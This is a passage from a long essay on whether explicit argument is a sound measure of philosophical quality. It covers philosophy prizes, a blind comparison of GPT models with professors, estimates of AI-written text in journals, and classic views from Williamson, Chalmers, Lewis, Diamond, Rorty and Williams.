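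According to AI Impacts, only one of the 90 entries was obviously the work of a language model, so the results mostly show how the judges treat human writing. The second-largest prize, $6,000, went to Thane Ruthenis, who defined philosophy as deriving new "ontologies", or ways of dividing reality into domains that people can study separately. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the four judges, found the essay full of interesting ideas but complained that many of them "felt merely stated instead of argued for". She also thought some of its confident conclusions didn't follow from what came before, and she wanted more engagement with reasons to doubt them. She still thought it deserved a top prize, writing that texts can be valuable for giving readers a lot to think about as well as for being rigorous enough to trust.

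Nguyen was also one of the raters for Cooper and colleagues' dataset, so someone who had applied that rubric was willing to reward a badly argued text for its ideas when the criteria allowed it. This is one judge and one essay, and an essay has more room for ideas than a short critique. But it suggests that the raters value some of what the rubric leaves out.

The judges still analyzed arguments, though. Nguyen made the same complaints about Ruthenis that a judge using a strict rubric would have made. Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000. Nguyen found no big original idea in Laine's essay but praised it for addressing nearly every objection soon after she thought of it. Laine argued that a lot of wisdom comes from reusing the results of past experience and computation instead of searching for a solution from scratch. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, replied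 with something close to a counterexample, a person who superstitiously copies her ancestors' practices and so reuses past results without being wise.

Rewarding ideas is also risky because judging their originality, unlike scoring validity, requires knowing what others have written. Another judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, had already seen many of Ruthenis's interesting ideas in the writings of the Rationalists, an online community with a long-standing interest in AI. He suspected that he would have greatly overestimated the essay's originality if he hadn't known those writings.

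In the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Think Essay Prize Shortlist Announced*, Jonas Faria Costa, a judge of the prize for school students, similarly divides the great essays of 2024 into those with "a more rigid argumentative approach" and a classic structure, and those that were very creative. He calls creativity "a very important factor in philosophy". He doesn't say that the creative essays lacked good arguments, so they might have done well under a rubric too. Stephen Law, who chaired the panel, writes that the clarity of the submissions made their content easier to judge.

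### Three years of blind scores

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared people with machines, which none of these judges did. They ran the comparison every year from 2023 to 2025 and recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students, all fluent in Chinese. Nine were students at the start and four were professors.

Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would best distinguish a human philosopher from a language model. One asked for a rigorous argument that we have free will, with premises, inference and conclusion. Another asked for an account of what pain feels like and a reflection on whether the account had captured it. Eleven professors outside the group each answered one question, chosen at random. GPT-3.5 answered all the questions in the first year, GPT-4 in the second and GPT-4.5 in the third.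 The participants then scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The participants wrote the rubric they used. Two of its six dimensions, clarity and argumentative rigour, belong to the argument-analysis standard. The other four are accuracy, coherence, philosophical depth and originality. For full marks on rigour, an answer has to be "logically impeccable" and deal with complex objections. The inclusion of clarity and rigour is some evidence that philosophers look for good arguments without being told to, and not only in English-speaking departments. But the participants gave depth and originality five points each, the same as rigour.

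In 2023 the model's answers averaged 2.85 out of 5 and the professors' 3.45. In 2024 the model had almost caught up, with 3.75 against 3.82. The table shows the 2025 scores, which were all higher for the model.

| Dimension | GPT-4.5 | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Coherence | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Argumentative rigour | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Philosophical depth | 4.1 | 3.7 |
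| Originality | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Average | 4.35 | 3.91 |

The participants also gave yearly interviews, in which they eventually became more sceptical. In 2023 most were unfamiliar with language models and hostile to them. By 2024 most were using one as an assistant, for example to collect different philosophers' definitions of the sublime. In 2025 they said that the models were good at logic and at reproducing knowledge, but they doubted that a model could do philosophy at all. One participant had tried to show that a model's argument for free will led to absurdity. The model returned to its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory, and he concluded that it doesn't feel the pressure of an argument as a human scholar does.

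The scores are weaker evidence against the professors than they look. A logician who drew the question about pain was working outside her field, and Meng and colleagues paid each participant only 40 yuan (about six dollars) a year, so some professors may not have tried hard. Two raters left the study in 2024 and two more in 2025. Meng and colleagues report no margins of error, and with about a dozen raters and eleven human answers, a difference of 0.2 on originality could easily be chance. The change over time is stronger evidence, because the professors' average rose by less than half a point while the model's rose by 1.5.

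### Did they move the goalposts?

Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes the version of the study published in 2026, which says that as participants recognised AI's formal competence, they "sharpened the boundaries" around genuinely philosophical thinking. He notes that a cynic would accuse the philosophers of defensively moving the goalposts. The researchers suggest instead that encountering AI made participants think harder about what matters in philosophy, such as lived experience, value judgments and the willingness to question one's own concepts. Weinberg suspects that both interpretations are partly right.

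Which interpretation fits better depends on the complaint. Some complaints were about the texts. For example, the participant who had attacked the argument for free will said that true profundity lies in questioning what seems self-evident, and that AI's answers always stay within a given framework. But a rater could have marked the answers down for that. Under the participants' own rubric, an answer could earn full marks for depth if it "powerfully challenges the foundations of the question itself", so it is hard to say that the rubric missed this quality. Yet the model's answers scored higher than the professors' on depth. The philosophers' best defence is that an answer could also earn full marks for engaging deeply with the philosophical tradition, which a model can do from its training data. Even so, the raters apparently didn't find the professors much better at questioning foundations,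 or the professors would have scored higher on depth.

Other complaints were about the thinker. One professor said in 2025 that philosophy comes from the experience of living in the world, and that a model, which has no such experience, has no real philosophical problems. No score for an anonymous answer could refute her, just as a moving apology written by a machine wouldn't persuade someone who thinks an apology is worthless unless the speaker is sorry. The philosopher Dan Kaufman (2026) makes a similar objection about research, criticising the idea that philosophy is about accumulating truths, however people arrive at them.

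Philosophers were already complaining about AI as a thinker before the models scored well, so they do not seem to have moved the goalposts by adding these complaints once the answers were good. In 2023, when the model's answers were clearly worse, one participant said that using AI for philosophy lacked reverence for slow reading and hard thinking. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. The philosophers did not find language models useful because the models lacked initiative and a sense of self, including memory, beliefs and consistency. The complaint about memory may now be out of date, since developers have since added it to many models.

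The charge is more plausible for originality. In the interviews, the participants treated originality as something only humans have, yet in the blind test they scored the model slightly higher on it than the professors. They didn't update their general beliefs when their own scores changed, which the researchers call "a failure of expectation calibration".

The study can't show whether the rubric caused the difference between the scores and the interviews, because other conditions also changed. Participants used the rubric to score particular answers without knowing who had written them. In the interviews, they had no rubric and were speaking about AI in general. A philosopher can believe, without contradiction, that models are mostly unoriginal and that one anonymous answer is fairly original. Meng and colleagues could have separated these effects by asking the raters, before they saw the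 rubric, which of two anonymous answers was the better philosophy. If the raters had picked the professors' answers and then given the model's answers higher scores, the rubric would be the likely cause.

### What journals have accepted

Journal referees usually judge without a detailed rubric, and some have accepted text that a language model wrote. *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, one of the best-known journals in ethics and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares himself to a heavy-handed supervisor of a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. The article shows that model-written text can meet a good journal's standards, but a human philosopher had decided what was worth arguing for.

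Most AI text in journals is probably undisclosed. Max Noichl, a philosopher at Utrecht University, won a prize in the 2024 competition for *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, an essay on using AI to map the philosophical literature. In it, he doubted that models like the best ones of that time could independently produce philosophy good and creative enough to interest us. Two years later, for *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl 2026), he ran an AI detector over philosophy papers from 2021 onwards, including a sample of about 12,000 published ones. He set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of the material from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predates ChatGPT. If that error rate holds for later papers, false positives account for only about one percentage point of the estimated 12%.

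Other uncertainties are larger. Noichl counted any text that a model had written or reworked, so the 12% includes papers whose authors wrote every argument themselves and used a model only to translate or polish the English. He suspects that his detector is worse than the best commercial one at recognising text from the newest models, which would make the estimate too low. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Weinberg passes on Noichl's warning that the figure depends on the detector and the threshold chosen. The sample also isn't mainly from leading journals. Noichl collected only 568 papers from *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, so nearly all of the 12,000 must have come from the two online archives he used, where authors deposit papers published in many different places.

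Even an exact figure for the share of published papers that are AI-assisted wouldn't show how referees treat such papers, because the share also depends on how many are submitted. Suppose journals get 1,000 submissions and accept 100, of which 12 are AI-assisted, so the published share is 12%. If 120 of the submissions were AI-assisted, referees accepted 10% of them and 10% of the rest. If 400 were AI-assisted, referees accepted only 3% of them, perhaps because the papers say little, and about 15% of the rest.

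The estimate casts doubt on Daniel Greco's impression that he has never refereed a submission that was both good and AI-written. If 12% of good papers contain AI text, a referee who has recommended 20 papers for publication has about a 92% chance of having recommended at least one that contains some. But AI may only have polished the English in much of that text, and Greco might not count that as AI-written.

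### Essays that philosophers know are by AI

Greco is also a judge in the first AI Philosophy Competition, a contest for mainly AI-generated essays. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. They could guide the model, and had to include a report explaining how they produced the essays. The top three essays win between $1,000 and $3,000 each, and the judges can divide a further $5,000 for creative methods as they see fit. The results are due at the end of January 2027. The organisers' announcement lists no criteria for a good essay, but it refers entrants to a website for the full details.

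If the judges receive no rubric, their choices and comments will be some of the best evidence yet of what philosophers value in AI-written work, though the judges may not represent philosophers in general. Brian Leiter wrote in *AI Philosophy Competition*, a post on his blog Leiter Reports, that the panel was good but leaned towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. His example was formal epistemology, which studies belief using logic and probability theory. But the panel also includes Herman Cappelen, who has written a book on conceptual engineering, the deliberate improvement of our concepts. He may give more credit for a new concept than most rubrics allow.

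The entries will also reflect human judgment. Somebody who generates 200 essays and submits the best three has done the hardest part of grading before the judges start, and the reports on method may show how common this was. The rules require a person behind every entry. Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, quotes the competition as saying that AI agents can enter by themselves, but a human "custodian" has to supply a real name and an email address. He had received an email from an AI agent calling itself Clips, which had finished a 2,300-word essay and couldn't find a custodian.

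A bigger problem for interpreting the results is that the judges know AI wrote the essays. The participants in Meng and colleagues' study were much harder on AI when they knew what they were discussing, so a harsh verdict from the panel could reflect the essays' quality or their origin. Schwitzgebel would say that the origin is a legitimate reason to expect less of the essays, but its influence still makes the verdict a poor measure of the essays themselves.

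Another prize comes closer to a fair comparison. Weinberg (2026), in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*, reports that the Marc Sanders Foundation will award two prizes in the philosophy of mind, each worth $20,000. Its traditional prize doesn't allow AI assistance, while a one-time pilot prize permits it without requiring it. Entrants to the pilot must remove anything that would reveal whether they used a model, or which one. The judges will know which competition a paper belongs to, but not whether a model helped with it. To test whether philosophers prefer human work, the foundation could mix the best papers from both competitions and have a new panel rank them without a rubric and without being told which competition each paper came from.

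## Is explicit argument a sound measure of philosophical quality?

Prizes and interviews show what some philosophers reward, but those philosophers could be rewarding the wrong things. Whether good philosophy has to consist of explicit argument is an old dispute, and it is hard to follow because people defend and attack claims of different strength:

- The merit claim: explicit argument is one thing that makes philosophy good, alongside others such as new concepts.
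- The necessity claim: a text without explicit argument isn't good philosophy, whatever else it has.
- The measure claim: the better a text argues, the better it is as philosophy, and nothing else counts.

A teacher who gives some marks for argument needs only the merit claim to justify her grading. If she fails every essay that lacks an argument, she needs the necessity claim. A grader who scores only argument and reports the result as philosophical quality needs the measure claim.

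### Williamson's case for discipline

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson defends precision in *Must Do Better* (2006). He imagines a conference in early Greece where people debate what everything is made of. Some say water, others air or fire, and nobody is very clear about what these answers mean. Physics and chemistry eventually grew out of such debates, though a bystander might have thought the question hopeless. Williamson infers that a question can start out confused and still lead to progress, provided that people work on it carefully enough.

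Williamson thinks philosophers, including analytic ones, often state important claims vaguely and hint at arguments instead of giving them, because they are in a hurry to reach the exciting part. One of his examples is a programme associated with Michael Dummett, on which we understand a sentence by knowing what would justify asserting it, rather than what would make it true. Its supporters needed a theory explaining how the meanings of a complex sentence's parts determine when it is assertible. Williamson complains that after decades of debate they had hardly tried to build one for ordinary language.

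Williamson's remedy is discipline, by which he means a systematic effort to conform to something outside one's own hunches, such as logic, the study of meaning, common sense, imagined cases or the results of another science. Conformity must be easier to recognise than the answer to the original question. If we could simply see whether the mind is physical, for example, we wouldn't need the discipline. Ease of checking is therefore a legitimate part of Williamson's defence.

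He also thinks precision takes courage. "Consciousness is bound up with the body" is almost impossible to refute. A writer who claims that "two people with physically identical brains always have the same experiences" may well be wrong, but a critic knows what would count against the claim, and everybody else can learn from the risk the writer took.

This supports the merit claim and comes close to the necessity claim. It doesn't support the measure claim, because Williamson wants several kinds of discipline at once, including the elegance and simplicity of theories, and thinks that relying on only one distorts the work.

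In *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better*, the logician Greg Restall (2025) describes Williamson as preferring precision and rigour to depth. He calls this one fruitful way to do philosophy, but questions where it leads. Williamson has concluded that everything exists necessarily, so that if your parents had never met, there would still have been something that could have been you. Restall argues that such conclusions depend partly on an idiosyncratic understanding of logic and semantics, and that a more orthodox one would undercut them. If he is right, Williamson's rigour did not protect him from a questionable choice of framework. Williamson's defenders can answer that Restall was able to blame the logic only because Williamson had stated it, and that an equally strange conclusion from a vaguer writer would have been harder to correct.

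### Finding the faulty line

When a writer states her premises, a reader can say which one is wrong. This happened to David Chalmers. Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), argues as follows:

1. Philosophers have not reached large convergence on answers to their big questions.
2. If they have not reached large convergence on answers, they have not reached large convergence on true answers.
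3. Therefore, philosophers have not reached large convergence on true answers to their big questions.

Line 2 is not a truth of logic, although it looks like one because people who converge on the truth must converge. Chalmers counts convergence as "large" only if it matches convergence in the hard sciences, and two colleagues showed him how line 2 could then be false. Suppose agreement among scientists had risen by 50 percentage points, always on false answers, while agreement among philosophers had risen by 10 points on true ones. Philosophers would have converged less than scientists overall, but more on the truth. Chalmers thinks the real sciences are nothing like this, so he keeps line 2, but he now has to defend it. He and his readers could easily have missed this gap if he had made the argument in a flowing essay.

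Readers can make such corrections without sharing a writer's outlook, and the practice also exists outside English-speaking departments. The Nyāya school of classical India taught a five-part form of argument, as in this example: (1) there is fire on the hill, (2) because there is smoke; (3) wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen; (4) there is smoke on this hill; (5) so there is fire on it. An opponent from a rival school could reply with a case of smoke without fire. A shared form like this lets people who disagree about nearly everything else identify where they disagree, though it doesn't settle how to translate a difficult text into premises.

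Stated premises also mean that readers don't have to take a writer's depth on trust. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), recalls studying the French Marxist Louis Althusser and his circle when he was young. He came to suspect that he had overvalued their ideas because he had worked so hard to extract them from the prose. Cohen proposes testing an obscure statement by adding or removing a "not". If the statement becomes no less plausible, it is probably too unclear to be worth the effort. Nonsense can fool editors too. In 2015 the journal *Badiou Studies* published a deliberately nonsensical article that two philosophers had submitted under the invented name Benedetta Tripodi.

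One objection is that readers can't do without trust. Neil Levy (2023) argues that a reader's attitude rightly affects, sometimes decisively, how good an argument seems to her. Few people would finish Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* if its reputation hadn't persuaded them that it was worth the effort. But readers have limited patience and tend to reserve it for authors they know, and an unknown writer needs less of it if she sets out her reasons.

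Cohen's worry is about evidence. It gives readers a reason not to believe a text is deep until somebody can say what it claims and why. Kant's book didn't become better philosophy when commentators made its arguments explicit, although readers then had better grounds for admiring it. So the case from trust supports the merit claim, and perhaps a rule for dealing with strangers' work, but doesn't establish the necessity claim.

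### Validity is cheap

Anyone can write a valid argument for any conclusion. Let C be whatever you like:

1. Grass is green.
2. If grass is green, then C.
3. Therefore, C.

Soundness is nearly as easy to achieve. On the standard reading in logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if C is true, both premises are true and the argument is sound. A theist can replace C with "God exists", and an atheist can replace it with "God does not exist". One of them will have a sound argument, but neither will have given the other any reason to change her mind.

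A useful argument needs premises that people have reason to accept before they accept its conclusion. Such premises are harder to find, and even when a philosopher finds them, an opponent can run the argument backwards. Here is an old argument for scepticism:

1. If you know that you have hands, you know that you are not a brain in a vat, fed its experiences by a computer.
2. You don't know that you are not a brain in a vat.
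3. Therefore, you don't know that you have hands.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore was more confident that he knew about ordinary objects such as his hands than he was of any sceptical premise. Somebody who shares his confidence can keep line 1 and argue in the other direction:

1. If you know that you have hands, you know that you are not a brain in a vat.
2. You know that you have hands.
3. Therefore, you know that you are not a brain in a vat.

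Both arguments are valid, and they share a premise. A grader who checked only the steps would have to give them the same mark. Two other philosophers reject line 1, for different reasons. Robert Nozick held that you can know one thing, see that a second follows from it, and still not know the second. Chalmers holds that if we are brains in vats, most of our ordinary beliefs are still true, so knowing that you have hands doesn't rule out being a brain in a vat.

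| Response | What it gives up | What is hard to accept |
|---|---|---|
| The sceptic's | You know that you have hands | Almost nobody knows anything about the world around her |
| Moore's | You don't know that you aren't a brain in a vat | You know this although everything would seem the same if you were |
| Nozick's | Knowing a thing means knowing what obviously follows from it | You know that you have hands, but not that you aren't a handless brain |
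| Chalmers's | Brains in vats are wrong about having hands | Some hands might ultimately consist of a computer's processes |

In the introduction to the first volume of his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), David Lewis wrote that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively. He allowed that Gettier may have done it with his cases against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Otherwise, people can keep a theory by accepting its counterintuitive consequences. We use arguments to find out what those consequences are, and then we have to decide which ones are acceptable. Lewis thought people might still disagree about that after they had found every argument there was.

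*Holes* (1970), a comic dialogue by David and Stephanie Lewis, shows a philosopher accepting strange consequences to keep his theory. Argle believes that only material objects exist. Bargle asks him about the holes in a piece of cheese. Argle answers that a hole is its lining, which is as material as the rest of the cheese. Bargle objects that the lining surrounds the hole, and things don't surround themselves. Argle replies that holes do. He stays consistent throughout, and a reader who finishes the dialogue knows much better what she would have to accept if she adopted his materialism.

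In *Knockdown Arguments*, Ballantyne (2013) notes that Lewis's view conflicts with common practice, since philosophers often write as though they had established their conclusions. Some have concluded from the lack of knockdown arguments that philosophers should stop aiming at arguments that would compel any sufficiently rational person, a position that Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* calls "equilibrism".

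Lewis supports the claim that explicit argument is a merit, because it takes careful argument to find out what accepting a view means giving up. But he weakens the claim that explicit argument measures philosophical quality. Two philosophers can make the same arguments with equal skill and differ in how well they judge what is worth giving up, and that judgment is surely part of being good at philosophy. A defender could reply that philosophers can argue for that judgment too, as Lewis did in his book defending possible worlds. But accepting the premises of that further argument also means giving something up, so someone still has to judge whether it is worth it.

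### Arguments that don't produce agreement

If arguments were good evidence for their conclusions, we might expect philosophers to converge on the answers. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that put 30 questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly analytic ones. About 47% responded. The only view with more than 80% support was that there is an external world and we can know about it. On 23 of the questions, the leading view had less than 60% support. In ethics, 26% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics.

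Mathematicians have done better with their big questions than philosophers have. They have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 and partly solved another seven. Chalmers compares these with the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), none of which has a universally agreed answer.

Chalmers argues that people in mathematics and science can start from axioms or observations that hardly anyone will deny and reach surprising conclusions, but in philosophy an opponent can nearly always deny a premise without much embarrassment. He admits that philosophers sometimes start by rejecting a conclusion and work backwards to find which premise they have to deny.

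Chalmers calls the result "sophisticated disagreement". Critics eliminate crude versions of a view, and its supporters develop better ones. For example, critics object that utilitarianism would let a surgeon cut up one healthy patient to save five others. Utilitarians may respond by adopting a version on which people shouldn't calculate consequences case by case. When Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone thinks succeed, the great majority of their suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views. The surgeon argument was among them, and Chalmers himself cites Gettier's argument as an example.

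None of this shows that philosophers argue badly. A defender of explicit argument can say that eliminating the crude versions is progress, and Chalmers agrees. Frances (2017), in *Extensive philosophical agreement and progress*, goes further and argues that philosophers agree about a great deal and that this suggests important progress. But some of that agreement doesn't settle which views are true. Daly, in *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, accepts that philosophers have come to agree that many views are viable, but two viable views can contradict each other.

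In *The Problem of Evil* (2006), Peter van Inwagen holds that a philosophical argument succeeds if it would bring an audience of ideally rational agnostics to believe its conclusion, even with an ideal opponent answering the advocate who presents it. He prefers this test to an ideal debate in which each side tries to convert the other. According to *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, he rejects conversion as a test because he doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could win over a determined opponent, however rational.

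Van Inwagen thinks that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion passes even this easier test. He reasons that if a well-known argument did pass, far more philosophers would accept its conclusion than now accept any substantive philosophical conclusion.

Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, dispute both van Inwagen's test and his verdict. One of their objections is that if an argument is so good that every ideally rational person already accepts its conclusion, there are no ideally rational agnostics for it to convert. The test then can't be applied to the arguments that should pass most easily. A supporter of van Inwagen might reply that the agnostics haven't heard the argument yet, but that works only if an ideal reasoner could have failed to think of it herself.

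Kelly and McGrath also deny that disagreement among actual philosophers is a good reason to think every argument fails the test. Chalmers agrees, because human beings are too far from ideal. But he adds a less demanding test, which an argument passes if it would persuade every competent agnostic. He expects few arguments for positive conclusions to pass that test either, because the most able philosophers disagree with one another roughly as much as other philosophers do.

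Nearly every argument fails these tests, which makes them poor standards for grading. A teacher who gave zero to every argument that wouldn't convert a neutral audience couldn't tell her best student from her worst. Chalmers describes a more modest standard that philosophers already use. An argument has "dialectical power" if its premises have some independent support that isn't too close to the conclusion, so that it might move someone undecided even though a committed opponent will reject a premise. Many philosophers can agree that an argument has this power while disagreeing about whether it ultimately persuades, which fits what the raters of critiques found. Persistent disagreement therefore does little to weaken the merit claim, but it does count against reading a high score for argument as a sign that the conclusion is true.

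### A new way of seeing

In *How I See Philosophy*, first published in 1956, Friedrich Waismann (1968) maintains that no philosopher has ever proved anything, and that people who look for proofs have misunderstood what philosophers do. He begins by promising to trace some lines of thought "without entering upon a close-knit argument". In his view, a philosopher builds a case by bringing out the weak points of a position, following its ideas to consequences that look unnatural, and offering another way of looking at the matter. He compares the philosopher to a barrister and the reader to a judge. He values the vision behind the case most and regards the rest as serving it.

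Wolenski, in *Philosophical Argumentations*, replies that Waismann never defines "proof" or "philosophical argument", although his view depends on the contrast between them. He also points out that Waismann credits past philosophers with original arguments, which seems a fair reading. A barrister's case is an argument by most people's standards, including those of teachers who accept inductive reasoning. So Waismann's objection weakens the claim that argument measures philosophical quality, since he ranks vision above the case for it, but it barely affects the claim that argument is necessary.

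Oskari Kuusela, writing on Wittgenstein, adds that a lack of conclusive arguments needn't mean that philosophy falls short of its rational aims. Wittgenstein compared philosophical explanations with explanations in aesthetics. Someone who can't hear what is good about a piece of music may hear it after a friend plays another piece for comparison. The friend hasn't proved anything, but she has done more than express a preference, because the listener can check the comparison for himself.

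The American philosopher Burton Dreben once told David Chalmers, "Great philosophers don't argue." His examples were Frege, Russell, Wittgenstein, Carnap and Quine, who in his view never really gave arguments for their positions. As Chalmers understood him, Dreben thought that arguments are so easy to rebut that giving them is a sign of weakness, and that it is better to state a thesis and develop it, so that readers have to deal with the thesis itself.

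Chalmers says this isn't strictly true of those five, and prefers a weaker version, on which great philosophers may argue but aren't great because of their arguments. Drawing advice from such a list is also a problem, because it includes five people who asserted bold theses and turned out to be worth reading but leaves out everyone who asserted bold theses and wasn't. An editor with an unsigned manuscript can't tell which group its author belongs to.

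### Coercion and attention

Nozick disliked the aim of forcing people to believe things. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he joked that philosophers might want arguments so powerful that "if a person refuses to accept the conclusion, he dies". *Boston Review*'s review of the book describes him as renouncing a whole tradition of "argument-combat".

Nozick wanted philosophers to explain how things are possible. We know that we have hands, and we apparently can't rule out being brains in vats, so how is knowledge possible? He answered that you know something only if you wouldn't believe it if it were false. If you had lost your hands in an accident, you wouldn't believe you had them, so you can know that you do. But a brain in a vat would still believe it wasn't one, so you can't know that you aren't. This explanation may not convert a sceptic, and Nozick didn't think it had to, since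 he wanted to understand how his own beliefs fit together.

Yet readers who don't want to be coerced still want to know whether an explanation works, and other philosophers tested Nozick's with counterexamples, as they would have tested any theory. Saul Kripke imagined a district full of fake barns that nobody could paint red. A visitor looks at a real red barn. If there weren't a red barn in front of him, he wouldn't believe there was one. But if there weren't a barn there, there might be a white fake, and he would believe it was a barn. So Nozick's theory seems to imply that the visitor can know he is looking at a red barn without knowing he is looking at a barn.

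The charge of coercion also fits some explicit arguments badly. A writer who numbers her premises shows readers exactly where they can disagree, which charm or a forceful style does not do. Nozick weakens the idea that philosophy should aim to compel agreement, but a supporter of the merit claim can give up that aim and still value numbered premises.

Cora Diamond's *Anything but Argument?* (1982) attacks the necessity claim more directly. It responds to Onora O'Neill's criticism of Stephen Clark's book on the moral status of animals. O'Neill complained that Clark never got beyond assertion to argument, so his appeal to the heart could persuade only readers already inclined to share his vision.

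Diamond rejects the assumption that the only options are argument and preaching to the converted. Dickens changed how many readers thought about children by getting them to see the world as a child sees it. He gave no premises, and not all his readers had agreed with him beforehand. He didn't trick them either, because what they came to see was really there. Diamond thinks moral philosophers need this ability to direct attention, and will neglect it if they trust only argument. She shared much of Singer's concern for animals but rejected his way of arguing for it.

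Stories can direct attention badly. D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), for example, won sympathy for the Ku Klux Klan. We therefore seem to need arguments to tell which changes of heart are improvements. Diamond can reply that viewers have other ways to criticise the film, such as pointing out its failure of attention: it shows almost nothing of what its black characters think or feel. To see this failure, a viewer needs to look at those characters properly, but she may not need a general principle about sympathy.

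That reply leaves the necessity claim in doubt, at least in ethics. But it is incomplete, because two viewers may disagree about what a character's life is really like, and they will then probably start giving reasons.

### Lawyers and historians

Waismann meant his comparison with a barrister kindly. Richard Rorty, who trained as an analytic philosopher and became one of the tradition's sharpest critics, used a similar one critically. In *Philosophy in America Today*, included in *Consequences of Pragmatism* (1982), he observed that analytic philosophers shared a skill but no longer shared a set of problems. An able philosopher could spot the flaw in any argument and construct the best possible argument for any view, however wrong-headed. Rorty thought this made her more like a lawyer than a scientist. He thought the skill had some value but gave philosophers no special authority over other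 parts of the culture.

Chalmers's admission about working backwards from a conclusion gives Rorty some support, since lawyers do the same for their clients. But courts use lawyers because a judge who hears the strongest case on each side is less likely to overlook something than one who hears a single sincere witness. Unlike a lawyer, a philosopher is also free to change her mind if her position requires her to deny premises that are too plausible.

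Rorty's argument is compatible with the claim that explicit argument is a merit in philosophy, because skill at argument can be useful without being all that matters. But it seriously weakens the claim that explicit argument is a sound measure of philosophical quality. If an able philosopher can write an excellent brief for any view, a high score for argument mainly reflects her ability and is weak evidence of whether the view was worth her time.

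Bernard Williams was harder to dismiss as an outsider, since he admired clear argument and was very good at it. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), he argued that philosophers shouldn't model their work on science, because they need to understand the history of the ideas they use. When scientists replace a theory, they can usually explain why the new one is better in terms that supporters of the old one could have accepted. Williams thought that defenders of the old hierarchies didn't lose to liberal ideas about equality by standards both sides shared, because the standards were changing too. A philosopher who ignores this history may take her starting points for timeless truths, and checking her premises against present-day intuitions won't reveal the mistake.

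He also disliked a familiar analytic style in which the writer tries to prevent every possible misunderstanding, including those that only a hostile or absurdly literal reader would have. Such prose may get full marks for clarity even though it makes it hard to see what matters.

A defender can reply that Williams's claim about history is itself a good explicit argument. Historians can dispute his account of liberalism, and philosophers can dispute what follows from it. That is true, but Williams had no reason to deny it, because his complaint is about what people put into the premises. Someone who knew no history could write a flawless argument about equality without understanding why the question takes the form it does. The argument-analysis standard would help her fix an invalid step, but it wouldn't lead her to study the history.

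### One text or a whole discipline?

Some defenders try to save the necessity claim by counting implicit arguments. They say, for example, that Dickens was arguing that children suffer and that suffering matters. But a willing interpreter can find an argument like that in almost any text, so if implicit arguments count, the necessity claim excludes almost nothing.

A more promising version applies to philosophers as a group. A community that never stated its reasons or looked for counterexamples would have no good way of finding its mistakes. But not every member has to do this in every text. Wittgenstein could describe games and leave it to others to ask whether a definition would cover them all. Chalmers and Andy Clark argued that a person's mind can extend into things outside her head, such as a notebook, and Chalmers suspects that the thesis and its framework have won over as many people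 as the arguments did.

On this version, a text without arguments can be good philosophy if it gives other people something worth arguing about. Readers often learn whether it has done so only years later. A grader who judges the text when it is new has to guess, and her guess may be poor if she has never seen a similar idea.
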